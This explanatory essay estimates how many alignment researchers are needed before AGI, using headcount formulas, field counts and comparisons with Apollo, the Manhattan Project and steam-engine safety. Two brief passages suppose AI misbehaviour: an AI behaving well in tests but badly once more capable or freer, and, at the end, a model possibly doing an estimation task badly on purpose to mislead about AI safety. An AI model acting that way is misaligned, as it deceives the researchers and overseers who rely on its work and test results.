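# Estimating how many alignment researchers are needed before AGI

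## How a headcount estimate is built

AI alignment is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers think they must finish this work before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Others set the deadline a little later, at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Research fields do not normally have deadlines, but setting one for alignment lets people ask how many researchers it would take to meet it.

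Several writers have tried to answer with numbers. They disagree about most of the inputs, some of them by a factor of ten or more, but the calculation has much the same shape each time. It uses these quantities:

- W, the required work, is the total that alignment would take from the first research to a solution, in person-years. A person-year is what one full-time equivalent (FTE) does in a year. An FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers who add up to one.
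- D is the part of W that researchers have already done.
- T is the number of years left before the deadline, usually a forecast date for AGI or superintelligence.
- s, the speed-up factor, is how many times more research a person completes per year with AI help than without it. With no help, s is 1.
- N is the headcount in FTEs, N₀ is the headcount today, and g is its yearly growth rate.

If the headcount stays constant, N people get through s × N × T person-years' worth of work before the deadline. Setting that equal to the work that remains gives the simplest formula:

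N = (W − D) / (s × T)

Suppose, for illustration, that 12,000 person-years of alignment work remain and AGI is five years away. Without AI help, the field would need 2,400 researchers. It would need 1,200 if AI doubled everyone's output, or if AGI were ten years away and AI gave no help.

Alignment research has been growing, though, so a constant headcount is a poor description of it. A field that grows by g a year has N₀ × (1+g)^t people after t years. Adding up their work over the whole period, which means integrating that expression from 0 to T, gives:

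work done in T years = s × N₀ × ((1+g)^T − 1) / ln(1+g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Realistic values come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most detailed public count of the field, which reports about 600 technical researchers, growing 21% a year. Over five years, 1.21^5 is 2.59, so the fraction is 1.59 / 0.191, or about 8.4. Multiplied by 600, that is about 5,000 person-years without any speed-up. The total would be 3,000 if the field stayed at 600 people, and about 9,800 if it grew 50% a year.

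How much the growth rate matters depends heavily on the deadline. Starting from 600 people and with no AI help, the formula gives these totals in person-years:

| Yearly growth | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 21% | 2,400 | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 9,800 | 84,000 |

Raising growth from 21% to 50% increases the total by less than half if three years are left, but more than quadruples it if ten years are left. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore gains much more from getting the present headcount and the speed-up right than from arguing about growth.

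The same formula can be solved for its inputs. If 12,000 person-years of work remain and the deadline is five years away, a field of 600 people growing at 21% a year finishes about two fifths of the work. To finish on time, it would need a speed-up factor of 2.4, growth of 60% a year, or a starting size of 1,400 people. With none of these changes, the deadline would have to be a little over eight years away.

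Both formulas treat s as a constant, although AI help will probably increase as the deadline approaches. A planner can use an average, but in a growing field it must be weighted towards the later years, when more people have the tools. The formulas also treat person-years as interchangeable, so that a thousand people working for one year equal a hundred working for ten, an assumption few people who have managed research fully accept.

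### Why headcount alone is a poor target

Another way to estimate the headcount, without W and T, is to ask how many people worked on comparable projects. McAleese did this in the discussion under his count, using figures he had ChatGPT collect. They ranged from one FTE, Isaac Newton, for the law of universal gravitation to some 400,000 for the Apollo programme. The extremes were no use as a guide, so he picked recent projects with a specific technical goal. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took about 2,000 researchers, plus some 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers. The ITER fusion experiment has about 2,000 engineers and scientists, and the CERN laboratory has about 3,000 researchers on site. McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

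That is a fair lesson, but projects with similar headcounts can involve very different amounts of work. The vaccine took about a year, so its researchers put in roughly 2,000 person-years. The genome project ran from 1990 to 2003, so the total would be 39,000 person-years if all 3,000 researchers had worked on it throughout, which they surely did not. Without AI help, 3,000 alignment researchers working for five years would put in 15,000 person-years, several times the vaccine's total and well under half the upper figure for the genome project. Whether that is enough depends on W, which this comparison does not estimate.

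### Olah's difficulty scale

Much of the argument about W refers to a diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Its horizontal axis marks five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and impossible. The steam engine stands for a hard but ordinary piece of engineering, and Apollo for a huge national programme. P vs. NP is a question in theoretical computer science, unsolved for more than fifty years, about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The diagram shows how different camps spread their probability across these levels, with a curve for each view, including an "Anthropic" one.

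The idea goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which says the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could lie anywhere on a spectrum "from very easy to impossible" and divides that spectrum into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort that can succeed. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, and nobody should build one. Anthropic didn't estimate how much labour any of the three would require.

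People have since read the labels in different ways. Evan Hubinger uses them for kinds of problem in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If developers only have to train away easily detected bad behaviour, the world is trivial or steam-engine. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the Apollo level is still very possible because the hardest parts of the problem, such as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, have not yet come up in practice.

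The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses the label as an analogy. It describes a hypothetical engineer in 1765 who has to build a steam-powered vehicle, has never heard of brakes, and dies if the first attempt goes wrong. On this reading, even a project that needs only a modest amount of work can end in disaster, because nobody can fix the design after a failure. Neither formula above includes the number of attempts allowed.

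A commenter on that essay took the scale to measure total effort, however people spend it, and suggested that one could "crudely replace the x-axis with" person-hours. This reading is useful for a headcount estimate because each label then stands for a value of W, and anyone willing to estimate how much work went into steam engines or Apollo can put a number into the formula. It works best in the middle of the scale. It fails at the far end, because an impossible task has no W, and it is doubtful that more hours are what a problem like P vs. NP needs.

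### How many people work on alignment now

The newest count, from Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only four companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, roughly 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat also points out that the count does not define safety work. At a company with hundreds of millions of users, a safety job may well consist of stopping misuse of an existing product rather than doing alignment research.

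The best source for the field as a whole is still McAleese's count from September 2025. He listed every organisation he could find that worked on technical AI safety, with its founding date and an estimated number of FTEs. The list has 70 organisations, of which 67 are still active, with a total of 604 FTEs. (The post first gave 620 because it counted Apart Research twice.) An exponential curve fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025 gave growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% in the number of organisations. A separate list of policy, governance and advocacy groups came to another 500 FTEs, which are not included in the calculations here. If the 21% rate held after September 2025, there were about 770 technical FTEs by the end of 2026.

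The figure for each organisation is less certain than the total suggests. McAleese said he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. His largest estimate is 50, for the British government's AI Security Institute. He estimates 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

Those last three numbers surprised readers most. One thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and had judged their size partly from the companies' research agendas. He accepted that he might be underestimating companies that were growing fast, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. His list gives the four companies 85 FTEs in all, with no entry for xAI, while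 Olson's figure is 373. Using her number instead would raise the total for the field from 604 to about 890. Neither source shows how much of the difference comes from hiring between the two counts, his caution, or her broader idea of safety.

The list also misses people who work outside AI safety organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, objected that it measures only the number of people at those organisations. Plenty of academics work on safety without calling it that, and the list left out several Chinese institutes that do use the term. The same researcher put the center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while the list has 10. McAleese agreed that the list was only a proxy. It would not include someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and divides her week between benchmarks and alignment methods, and he said he might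 add an "other" category for such people.

A headcount can also be too high, because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety. The clearest case is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which is listed at 25 FTEs on the policy list. A member of its staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of that work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, and McAleese conceded that he might have overestimated. On the technical side, the Berkeley researcher expected that more people had been missed than wrongly counted, and the lab figures make that likely.

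### The 2022 estimate and the growth rate

McAleese's first estimate, in a 2022 post, was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. The growth model from that post predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The new count of 604 is a quarter higher, but this is weaker evidence of faster-than-expected growth than it looks, because the two totals measure somewhat different things. The 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier one left out, some of which already existed in 2022. The earlier total included about 80 independent researchers and others outside the named organisations, a group almost absent from the new list.

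The estimates for past years changed even more. One reader noticed that McAleese now showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, up from fewer than 50 in his 2022 post. The reader argued that if each new count finds people who had been in the field for years, the present count is probably missing people too. Past revisions suggest that the true number is 50 to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people in 2025. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed the model. Only the added organisations support the reader's argument. The 2022 model had each organisation grow steadily from its founding to its current size. The 2025 model used the current size for every year of the organisation's existence, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. Another reader, who remembered the field in 2015, thought that at most 30 people had worked on catastrophic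 risk from AI then, compared with about 50 in the new model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

The discussion did not mention that if past headcounts are too high, the curve is too flat and the 21% estimate for g is too low. The organisations on the list that existed by 2016 add up to 108 FTEs. Growing from 108 to 604 in nine years takes 21% a year, while starting from 50 would take 32%. The 2022 model, which accounted for growth within organisations, estimated 28%. In effect, the 2025 curve records when organisations were founded and leaves out later hiring. Another reader suspected that growth was already levelling off, since the curve flattens in 2025. McAleese answered that the year was not over and that its new organisations were still missing from the data.

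Uncertainty about today's headcount affects the estimate more than uncertainty about growth, at least over a short period. Starting from 600 people, raising annual growth from 21% to 32% increases the five-year total from 5,000 to 6,500 person-years. Starting from 1,200 people with 21% growth gives a total of 10,000.

A narrower definition lowers the count. The 604 include 100 people at three organisations that mainly test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and 21 at AI security groups. Without them, about 480 remain. Only eight work at organisations that McAleese classifies as agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Someone who believes that alignment depends on a breakthrough in that theory would put the relevant field in 2025 closer to eight people than to 600.

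A planner has to use the same definition for W and D as for N₀. If the headcount includes OpenAI's 200 safety staff, and part of their job is to stop misuse of current products, the required total has to include that work too. Otherwise the field will look much better equipped, even though the gap between the people available and the people needed may not have shrunk at all.

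## The case for a workforce of Apollo or Manhattan size

Nobody has measured how much work alignment needs, so planners often estimate W from a large technical project that succeeded, usually the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project. They add up the labour behind it and assume that alignment is about as hard.

In *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, a 2024 talk to the AI Alignment Network in Japan, Ryan Kidd used the Apollo programme to estimate how many researchers AI safety might need. Kidd was then co-director of MATS, which trains new researchers under established mentors, and has been its CEO since 2026. He showed a chart relating a problem's difficulty to the number of researchers needed to solve it, and said he didn't perfectly agree with this model but found it useful. If making AI safe is as hard as Apollo, it might take around 90,000 scientists and engineers. The field was growing 28%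 a year, the same rate as in McAleese's 2022 model. Kidd said this growth was not close to enough, with AGI expected in 2031 and transformative AI in 2039.

He defined AGI using the forecasting site Metaculus's criteria, which require a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, and score well on benchmarks of general knowledge and programming. He defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow 20 to 30% a year.

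A field of 500 people in 2024, growing at 28% a year, would have about 2,800 people in 2031, 20,000 in 2039 and 90,000 in 2045. To reach 90,000 by 2031, it would have to more than double every year. The shortfall is even larger in person-years, because Apollo's engineers worked for years and most of the alignment researchers would have joined only recently. By 2031 the field would have put in about 9,400 person-years, compared with 810,000 for Apollo according to a later calculation by Kidd.

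### The longer calculation

That calculation is in a short post on the forum LessWrong, which appears in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. Kidd asked how fast the field should grow and tried to ground the answer in other people's predictions. He used three inputs:

- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, seemed to think that near-term and plausibly safe AI systems could make AI research and development 30 times faster. Kidd assumed that every safety researcher would get the same speed-up.
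- Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, expected less than three years between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Kidd took this to mean about three years in which to align AGI with AI help.
- Apollo needed 90,000 FTE scientists and engineers for nine years, which is 810,000 person-years. Kidd assumed that alignment would need as many.

Putting these into the simplest formula gives 810,000 / (30 × 3), or 9,000 researchers. A field of 500 people growing 28% a year takes about 12 years to reach that size.

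The estimate depends most on the speed-up, without which the same three years would require 270,000 people. Greenblatt's figure was for AI research in general, and whether alignment research would speed up as much is one of the most disputed questions in the subject. The calculation also ignores work done before the three years begin, but this makes little difference. While growing from 500 to 9,000 people, the field would put in about 34,000 person-years, only 4% of the total, because each later researcher counts as thirty.

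The Manhattan Project gives a much lower target. If it took 25,000 scientists and engineers five years, or 125,000 person-years, the same division gives about 1,400 researchers. A field of 500 would grow to that size in four years.

The choice between the two projects as a comparison can determine whether the field is projected to succeed. If the three years end in 2031, Kidd's date, they begin in 2028. A field of 500 people in 2024 that grew 28% a year would have about 1,340 people at the start of 2028. If that growth continued and everyone worked 30 times faster than now, the field would do the equivalent of roughly 180,000 person-years of work at today's speed by 2031. That is more than enough for a Manhattan-sized problem but less than a quarter of what an Apollo-sized one needs.

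More recent headcounts bring the targets closer, but how much closer depends on who is included. McAleese's trend gives about 770 technical FTEs for the end of 2026. From there, 28% annual growth would take two and a half years to reach 1,400 and ten years to reach 9,000. Kidd has since put the AI safety field at 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs, which is already above 1,400 and would reach 9,000 in three to six years at the same rate. But Kidd's estimate covers all of AI safety, so using it would require W to include more than alignment.

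Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he appreciated the spirit of the exercise but found it "a bit too wacky to be that informative". He thought Greenblatt's and Davidson's predictions were inconsistent, presumably because a thirtyfold acceleration of AI research would make the last stretch much shorter than three years. He also found it odd to treat the arrival of AI that can do everything as the deadline for solving alignment, and to measure the work against Apollo or Manhattan. He didn't know what Kidd's Manhattan numbers meant. As far as he knew, Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, had about 2,500 scientists and engineers, and most of the people elsewhere on the project were purifying nuclear material.

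### How many people worked on Apollo

People usually say that Apollo employed 400,000 people. According to ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, the programme employed more than that at its peak in 1967. Apollo11Space, an enthusiasts' site, lists 33,200 federal employees and 377,000 contractors for the mid-1960s, a total of 410,200.

Those people worked for NASA, though, which had other programs besides Apollo. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, write that Apollo was never more than 60% of the agency's effort. Its share of the money was a little higher in the peak year, fiscal 1966, when it received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). If staff followed effort or money, Apollo had something like 245,000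 to 275,000 people at its peak.

Most of the Apollo workforce was not doing research. Van Nimmen and colleagues report that by fiscal 1962, 90% of NASA's spending went to outside contractors for goods and services, much of it manufacturing. According to *The Program Management Concept*, a chapter of a NASA history, the main contractors for the Saturn rockets had more than 250 subcontractors, and together they supplied millions of parts. NASA's procurement actions rose from about 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965.

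Kidd was right to count scientists and engineers instead of everyone. His 90,000 would be a little under a quarter of the 400,000, which is plausible. Scientists and engineers made up 45% of staff at NASA's centre for human spaceflight in mid-1963, according to the official table in *Personnel Growth*, but that centre mostly designed spacecraft and supervised contractors, and a factory needs more machinists. It is less clear whether the 90,000 covers only Apollo or all of NASA. If it covers all of NASA, Apollo's part would be 54,000 to 60,000.

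A bigger problem is that multiplying 90,000 by nine assumes everyone worked on Apollo for all nine years, and they didn't. In June 1961, a month after President Kennedy called for a Moon landing, the human spaceflight centre had 354 scientists and engineers. Two years later it had 1,514. *Searching for Order*, a chapter of the official history of the Apollo spacecraft, reports that NASA's administrator expected appropriations and manpower to peak in 1965 and 1966, three years before the first landing. Launch crews peaked later. According to *Moonport*, the official history of the launch site, 17,000 people worked on Apollo launch operations there in 1968, and only half as many by mid-1970. Factory staff were leaving while launch crews were still growing, so even adding up each group's peak headcount would give too high a total.

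Apollo's total engineering labour can be roughly estimated from its budget. The Congressional Research Service puts the programme's total cost at $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years, about 6.5 times the $3.0 billion spent in the peak year. If the number of engineers rose and fell with spending, a peak of 90,000 implies about 585,000 person-years. The estimate is crude, because the budget also covered metal and fuel, and prices rose over the period. It also includes the later landings, which a planner interested only in the first success could leave out. Still, it is better than multiplying the peak by nine, which gives 810,000, and much better than multiplying it by all 14 fiscal years, which gives 1.26 million.

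Estimates that count every worker are larger still. Roger Dearnaley, who has also estimated how much work alignment needs, puts NASA and Apollo at 3.2 to 3.6 million person-years, equivalent to a constant workforce of 400,000 over eight or nine years. With a 30-fold speed-up, doing that much work in three years would take 36,000 to 40,000 alignment researchers. This total is less useful for planning research than the smaller ones because it includes manual workers such as riveters, whose equivalent nobody proposes hiring for alignment.

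### How much of the Manhattan Project was research

The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) took the figures in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* from a once-secret personnel report. The project was little more than talk and paper in late 1942, but at its peak in June 1944 it had 125,310 contractor employees. Construction crews at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State made up much of the early workforce, and later most people ran the finished plants. Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most, which agrees with Shlegeris's figure.

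Many more people than that worked on the project at some point. Wellerstein estimates about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, some 485,000 of them before the war ended. Average monthly turnover among construction workers was 20% at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. With about 17% of the workforce leaving each month, the average job lasted around six months. Half a million people staying six months each comes to 250,000 person-years, or somewhat less allowing for those who had only recently started. A reasonable guess for the whole workforce up to August 1945 is therefore 200,000 to 250,000 person-years. Multiplying 600,000 hires by five years would give three million, which is far too high given the turnover.

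This makes the 125,000 person-years in the Manhattan calculation look too high. They would be at least half of the project's labour, even though most of that labour went into building and running plants. The mistake, as with Apollo, is to count peak staffing for every year of the project. A table that the historian Stan Norris posted under Wellerstein's article shows spending of $16 million in 1942, $939 million in 1944 and $2.19 billion in all. Total spending was therefore equal to 2.3 years at the 1944 rate. If staffing rose and fell with spending, 25,000 technical staff at the peak would mean about 58,000 person-years.

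It is harder to say whether 25,000 is the right number of technical staff, because that depends on what counts as research. The project's spending suggests a lower number. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945. About 80% went on plants for making the uranium and plutonium, 4% on Los Alamos, and another 4% on a separate research and development budget. If the other laboratories employed as many people per dollar as Los Alamos, they and Los Alamos together had perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 people.

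The Manhattan Project's plants were themselves a hard research problem, so their workforce may be relevant to alignment even though a safe training method, once found, is software and needs no Oak Ridge. Wellerstein points out that physicists around the world already understood chain reactions and the basic ideas of enrichment, but lacked the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how. Patent officers on the project recorded 5,600 inventions, covering everything from the raw ore to the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

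On the other hand, the Soviet Union needed about as many people to build its own bomb, some 600,000 by the estimates Wellerstein has seen, even though its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and had stolen American designs. If most of the American labour had gone into working out what to do, copying the result should have taken far fewer people. So most of the 125,310 people don't belong in an estimate of research, but counting only those at Los Alamos leaves out thousands of others who were solving problems nobody had solved before.

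### How the target moves

Each of these choices changes the number of alignment researchers needed. The table holds the other inputs fixed at a 30-fold speed-up, three years of AI-assisted work, and a field that starts with 500 people and grows 28% a year.

| Work assumed | Person-years | Researchers needed | Years to reach that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, all staff at the peak × 9 years | 3,600,000 | 40,000 | 18 |
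| Apollo, 90,000 scientists and engineers × 9 years | 810,000 | 9,000 | 12 |
| The same, corrected for the rise and fall in spending | 585,000 | 6,500 | 10 |
| The same, if the 90,000 worked for all of NASA and 60% of them on Apollo | 350,000 | 3,900 | 8 |
| Manhattan, all staff at the peak × 5 years | 625,000 | 6,900 | 11 |
| Manhattan, 25,000 technical staff × 5 years | 125,000 | 1,400 | 4 |
| The same, corrected for the rise and fall in spending | 58,000 | 640 | 1 |
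| Los Alamos only, 2,500 × 5 years | 12,500 | 140 | 0 |

The highest target is nearly 300 times the lowest, even though every row comes from either Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Without the rows that count construction workers and machinists, the targets still range from 140 to 9,000. Someone could therefore choose a row to argue either that the field is already large enough or that it is hopelessly small.

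The last column varies much less because growth compounds. At 28% a year, a field doubles in 2.8 years, so halving the target brings the date forward by only 2.8 years. A tenfold mistake in W moves the date by a little over nine years. An error of that size would be tolerable in a plan for the middle of the century, but with AGI due in 2031, it is longer than the whole planning period.

### Whether alignment resembles either project

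Even an exact count of Apollo's engineers would be useful only if alignment needed a similar amount of work, and there are reasons to doubt that either Apollo or the Manhattan Project is a good guide.

The Congressional Research Service made its comparison because some members of Congress wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion and Apollo $98 billion. Federal research on energy technology had cost $118 billion since the 1973 oil shock, but most observers thought it less successful than either project. That money was spread over 35 years, so annual funding was usually lower, though from 1975 to 1980 it matched Apollo's average of $7 billion a year.

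The analysts thought much of the difference came from the goals. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb, and Apollo had to land Americans on the Moon and bring them home. Energy research had to produce something clean, affordable and reliable that private companies would want to buy. Alignment looks more like energy research, because an AI system's developers, its users and the general public may want different things from it. Alignment also has no equivalent of the Trinity explosion in July 1945, which showed everyone present that the plutonium bomb worked. An AI system that behaves well in every test may still behave badly once it is more capable or has more freedom, which is Hubinger's worry about the hard parts that have not yet come up. Without a clear test, a field could put in as many person-years as Apollo did and still not know whether it had finished.

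Both projects also started with most of the science in place. Missile programmes had already made large liquid-fuelled rockets practical when NASA opened in 1958. NASA absorbed 8,000 people from its predecessor, and within two years it also had the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Wernher von Braun's rocket team, including the Saturn rocket project. The 810,000 person-years exclude the work those people did before Apollo. Apollo's figure is therefore W − D, the work that remained after decades of rocketry, rather than the total, W. Using it as the total for alignment understates the amount of work the comparison implies.

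Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, called alignment a pre-paradigmatic field, meaning that researchers have not yet settled on shared concepts and methods. He saw this as a reason to hire, because the field needed more plans, especially for the worst case, and a range of research programmes unlikely to fail for the same reasons. The Manhattan Project partly supports his argument. Its managers didn't know which way of making bomb fuel would work, so they paid for several. Hanford made plutonium, while Oak Ridge enriched uranium by three different methods. They also built heavy-water plants as a backup and barely used them. But they were choosing among methods that physicists could already describe. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* says that such a project needs, among other things, a fairly narrow set of concepts, theories and tools, enough for a rough roadmap. Its author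 did not think the conditions for the project existed yet.

The Manhattan Project's cost was also hard to estimate, even though the people in charge had a single goal and settled physics. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project ran until 1946 and cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. It would be surprising if anyone could estimate alignment work more accurately by analogy.

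People remember these two projects partly because they succeeded. In a report on the development of atomic weapons, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) gives many examples of nations that failed to meet some requirement for a bomb. Germany is the best known. Wellerstein writes that its scientists were not far behind in their understanding but never got near an industrial programme. A planner who looks only at finished projects leaves out problems that would have taken ten times as much work, or that no amount of work would have solved. The average amount of work in successful projects is therefore too low an estimate for a problem whose difficulty nobody knows yet.

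*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) scales the two projects by their share of national income rather than by labour. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and the same share in 2025 would be about $122 billion a year. For NASA at the height of Apollo, the paper uses 0.8%, or $244 billion. The paper is about how quickly the government could build more powerful AI, not how to align it, and it assumes the money is spent on chips. But its figures show that the estimated number of researchers depends heavily on whether one scales by spending or by labour. If an alignment researcher with plenty of computing cost $1 million a year, which is only an assumption, $122 billion would pay for 122,000 of them, nearly 90 times the 1,400 that comes from counting Manhattan's person-years.

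In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as a model for a national AGI programme because it involved the whole of society, while the Manhattan Project was narrowly focused. That is a sensible reason for choosing how to organise a project, but it does not help estimate how many person-years alignment will take. A planner who chose Apollo for that reason would multiply the Manhattan target by more than six with no new evidence about alignment.

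### Other projects to borrow from

Several of the other projects on McAleese's list give much lower targets, which the field passed years ago. With a 30-fold speed-up over three years, the upper figure for the Human Genome Project, 39,000 person-years, would mean about 430 alignment researchers. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine would mean 22, and Newton's law of gravitation would mean less than one, even if Newton spent 20 years on it.

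The smaller projects have the same weakness as Apollo, some to a greater degree. The vaccine's researchers relied on decades of earlier work on messenger RNA and coronaviruses, and Newton had Kepler's laws and Galileo's experiments. Sequencing the genome was a huge job, but it had a clear endpoint, and everyone involved could tell how much of the sequence they had.

ITER and CERN are harder to use as comparisons but perhaps more instructive. CERN's headcount depends on whether one includes its roughly 15,000 collaborators around the world as well as the researchers on site, and the laboratory has no end date. Some people in the field prefer it to the Manhattan Project as a model because it is more recent and not military. ITER began in 2006. If it had always had its present technical staff of 2,000, they would have put in 40,000 person-years by 2026, equal to the upper estimate for the genome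 project, and the reactor is still not finished. ITER is most like alignment in that nobody yet knows how much work it will take in total, which is true of no other project on the list.

One participant in the discussion under McAleese's count suggested comparing the field's size with the number of people working on climate change. Someone objected that the government's count of "green jobs" was the wrong comparison because those are not research jobs. The same objection applies to the count of 400,000 people who worked on Apollo.

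### The defence of a rough upper bound

The best defence of the Apollo comparison, which Kidd did not present as a measurement, rests on the risk of aiming too low rather than on the accuracy of the figure. In the same discussion, a reader granted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought it much worse to aim too low than too high. The reader added that the field could be using even its existing resources much faster. On this view, a planner should choose a generous figure. If 9,000 people turn out to be three times too many, funders will have wasted money and some researchers will have spent years on work that others would have done, but if 1,400 turn out to be too few, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

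A planner can also use a generous figure to decide what kind of growth to prepare for. At its current rate of growth, the field could reach 1,400 in a few years. To reach 9,000 before the early 2030s, it would have to grow several times faster than it has, so anyone who takes that target seriously has to start looking for new sources of people now. For this purpose, the comparison only needs to be right to within a factor of two or three, and the corrected Apollo rows, from 3,900 to 6,500, lead to the same conclusion as Kidd's 9,000.

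This defence is weaker if Apollo is not an upper bound, and Olah's scale includes two harder categories, P vs. NP and impossible. Even an Apollo-sized problem could require more than 9,000 people, since a speed-up of 10 instead of 30 would raise the number to 27,000. The target of 9,000 is generous for someone who already believes that alignment is a large engineering problem and that AI will do most of the work. But if alignment depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the field could hire all 9,000 people and be no closer to a solution.

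## The case for measuring from the work already done

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (Dearnaley, 2026) uses what alignment researchers have learned in 25 years to estimate how hard the problem is. Planners who borrow a total from Apollo or the Manhattan Project don't use this evidence. Dearnaley, who has followed the subject since 2009, estimates how much labour went into the problems on Olah's difficulty scale and how much has gone into alignment so far. He then compares progress in alignment with how far the makers of steam engines and rockets had got after the same amount of work. If alignment researchers have got less far, alignment is probably the harder problem.

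### The labour behind the labels

For the steam engine, Dearnaley counts only the work that made it safe. Early engines worked well enough but often exploded and killed people, so the safety work can be separated from the rest, and it is a closer match for AI safety than the whole history of steam power. He asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, for a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities) covering people whose main work was making steam safer.

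| Period | Work | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | Inventors' work on safety valves and pressure control | 100–300 |
| 1820–1880 | The science of thermodynamics | 500–1,200 |
| 1850–1900 | Materials testing, valve engineering and safety codes | 2,000–8,000 |
| 1855–1900 | Boiler inspection | 10,000–20,000 |

Dearnaley estimates that steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over 200 years, although the table's rows add up to slightly less. The estimate for inspectors, who make up at least two thirds of the total, is the least reliable. A note beside their row describes 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The row's smaller figure could be right if there were few inspectors at first, but the table doesn't explain the difference. Without the inspectors, the total is 2,600 to 9,500 person-years.

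His figure for rocketry includes every kind of worker and consists almost entirely of Apollo's three million or more person-years. The rest is still useful because it estimates the earlier work that Kidd's Apollo total leaves out. Pioneers such as Robert Goddard account for 250 to 350 person-years up to 1945, and the German V-2 programme for 3,000 to 5,250. American missile and rocket work from 1945 to 1960 adds another 86,000 to 113,000.

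The estimated effort for P vs. NP is surprisingly small. Mathematicians have put perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into it since Stephen Cook framed the problem 55 years ago. They have ruled out three lines of attack and have hopes for others. Dearnaley puts the eventual total at 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, based on an admittedly arbitrary guess at how much work remains. That is about the same as steam engine safety and far below Apollo, even though P vs. NP is harder than either on Olah's scale.

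He concludes that the scale measures effort up to a point somewhere after Apollo. Beyond that, it measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which a government cannot get just by hiring more people.

### How much work alignment has had

Dearnaley starts his count in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he regards as the field's founder, published *Creating Friendly AI*. He wanted to include anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on AI safety, counting only the time they spend on it. McAleese's list is stricter, so Dearnaley asked Claude and ChatGPT models to estimate the total from McAleese's data, sometimes with further online research.

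| Model | Basis | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | McAleese's own criteria | 5,000–7,500 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Mainly McAleese's data, wider criteria | 3,500–7,900 |
| Claude 4.6 | Mainly McAleese's data, wider criteria | 3,800–12,600 |
| Claude Opus, first attempt | The same plus other sources | 4,500–12,000 |
| Claude Opus, second attempt | The same plus other sources | 5,300–8,700 |
| ChatGPT, first attempt | The same plus other sources | 9,000–23,000 |
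| ChatGPT, second attempt | The same plus other sources | 12,000–26,000 |

He then added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research on how language models learn, much as he had included thermodynamics in the steam estimate. The lowest and highest results under the wider criteria were 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 10,000.

The models disagreed mainly about how many people McAleese had missed, and Dearnaley couldn't find out why. He wondered whether one of them was deliberately doing the task badly, but he couldn't decide whether a model trying to mislead people about AI safety would overstate or understate the work done so far.

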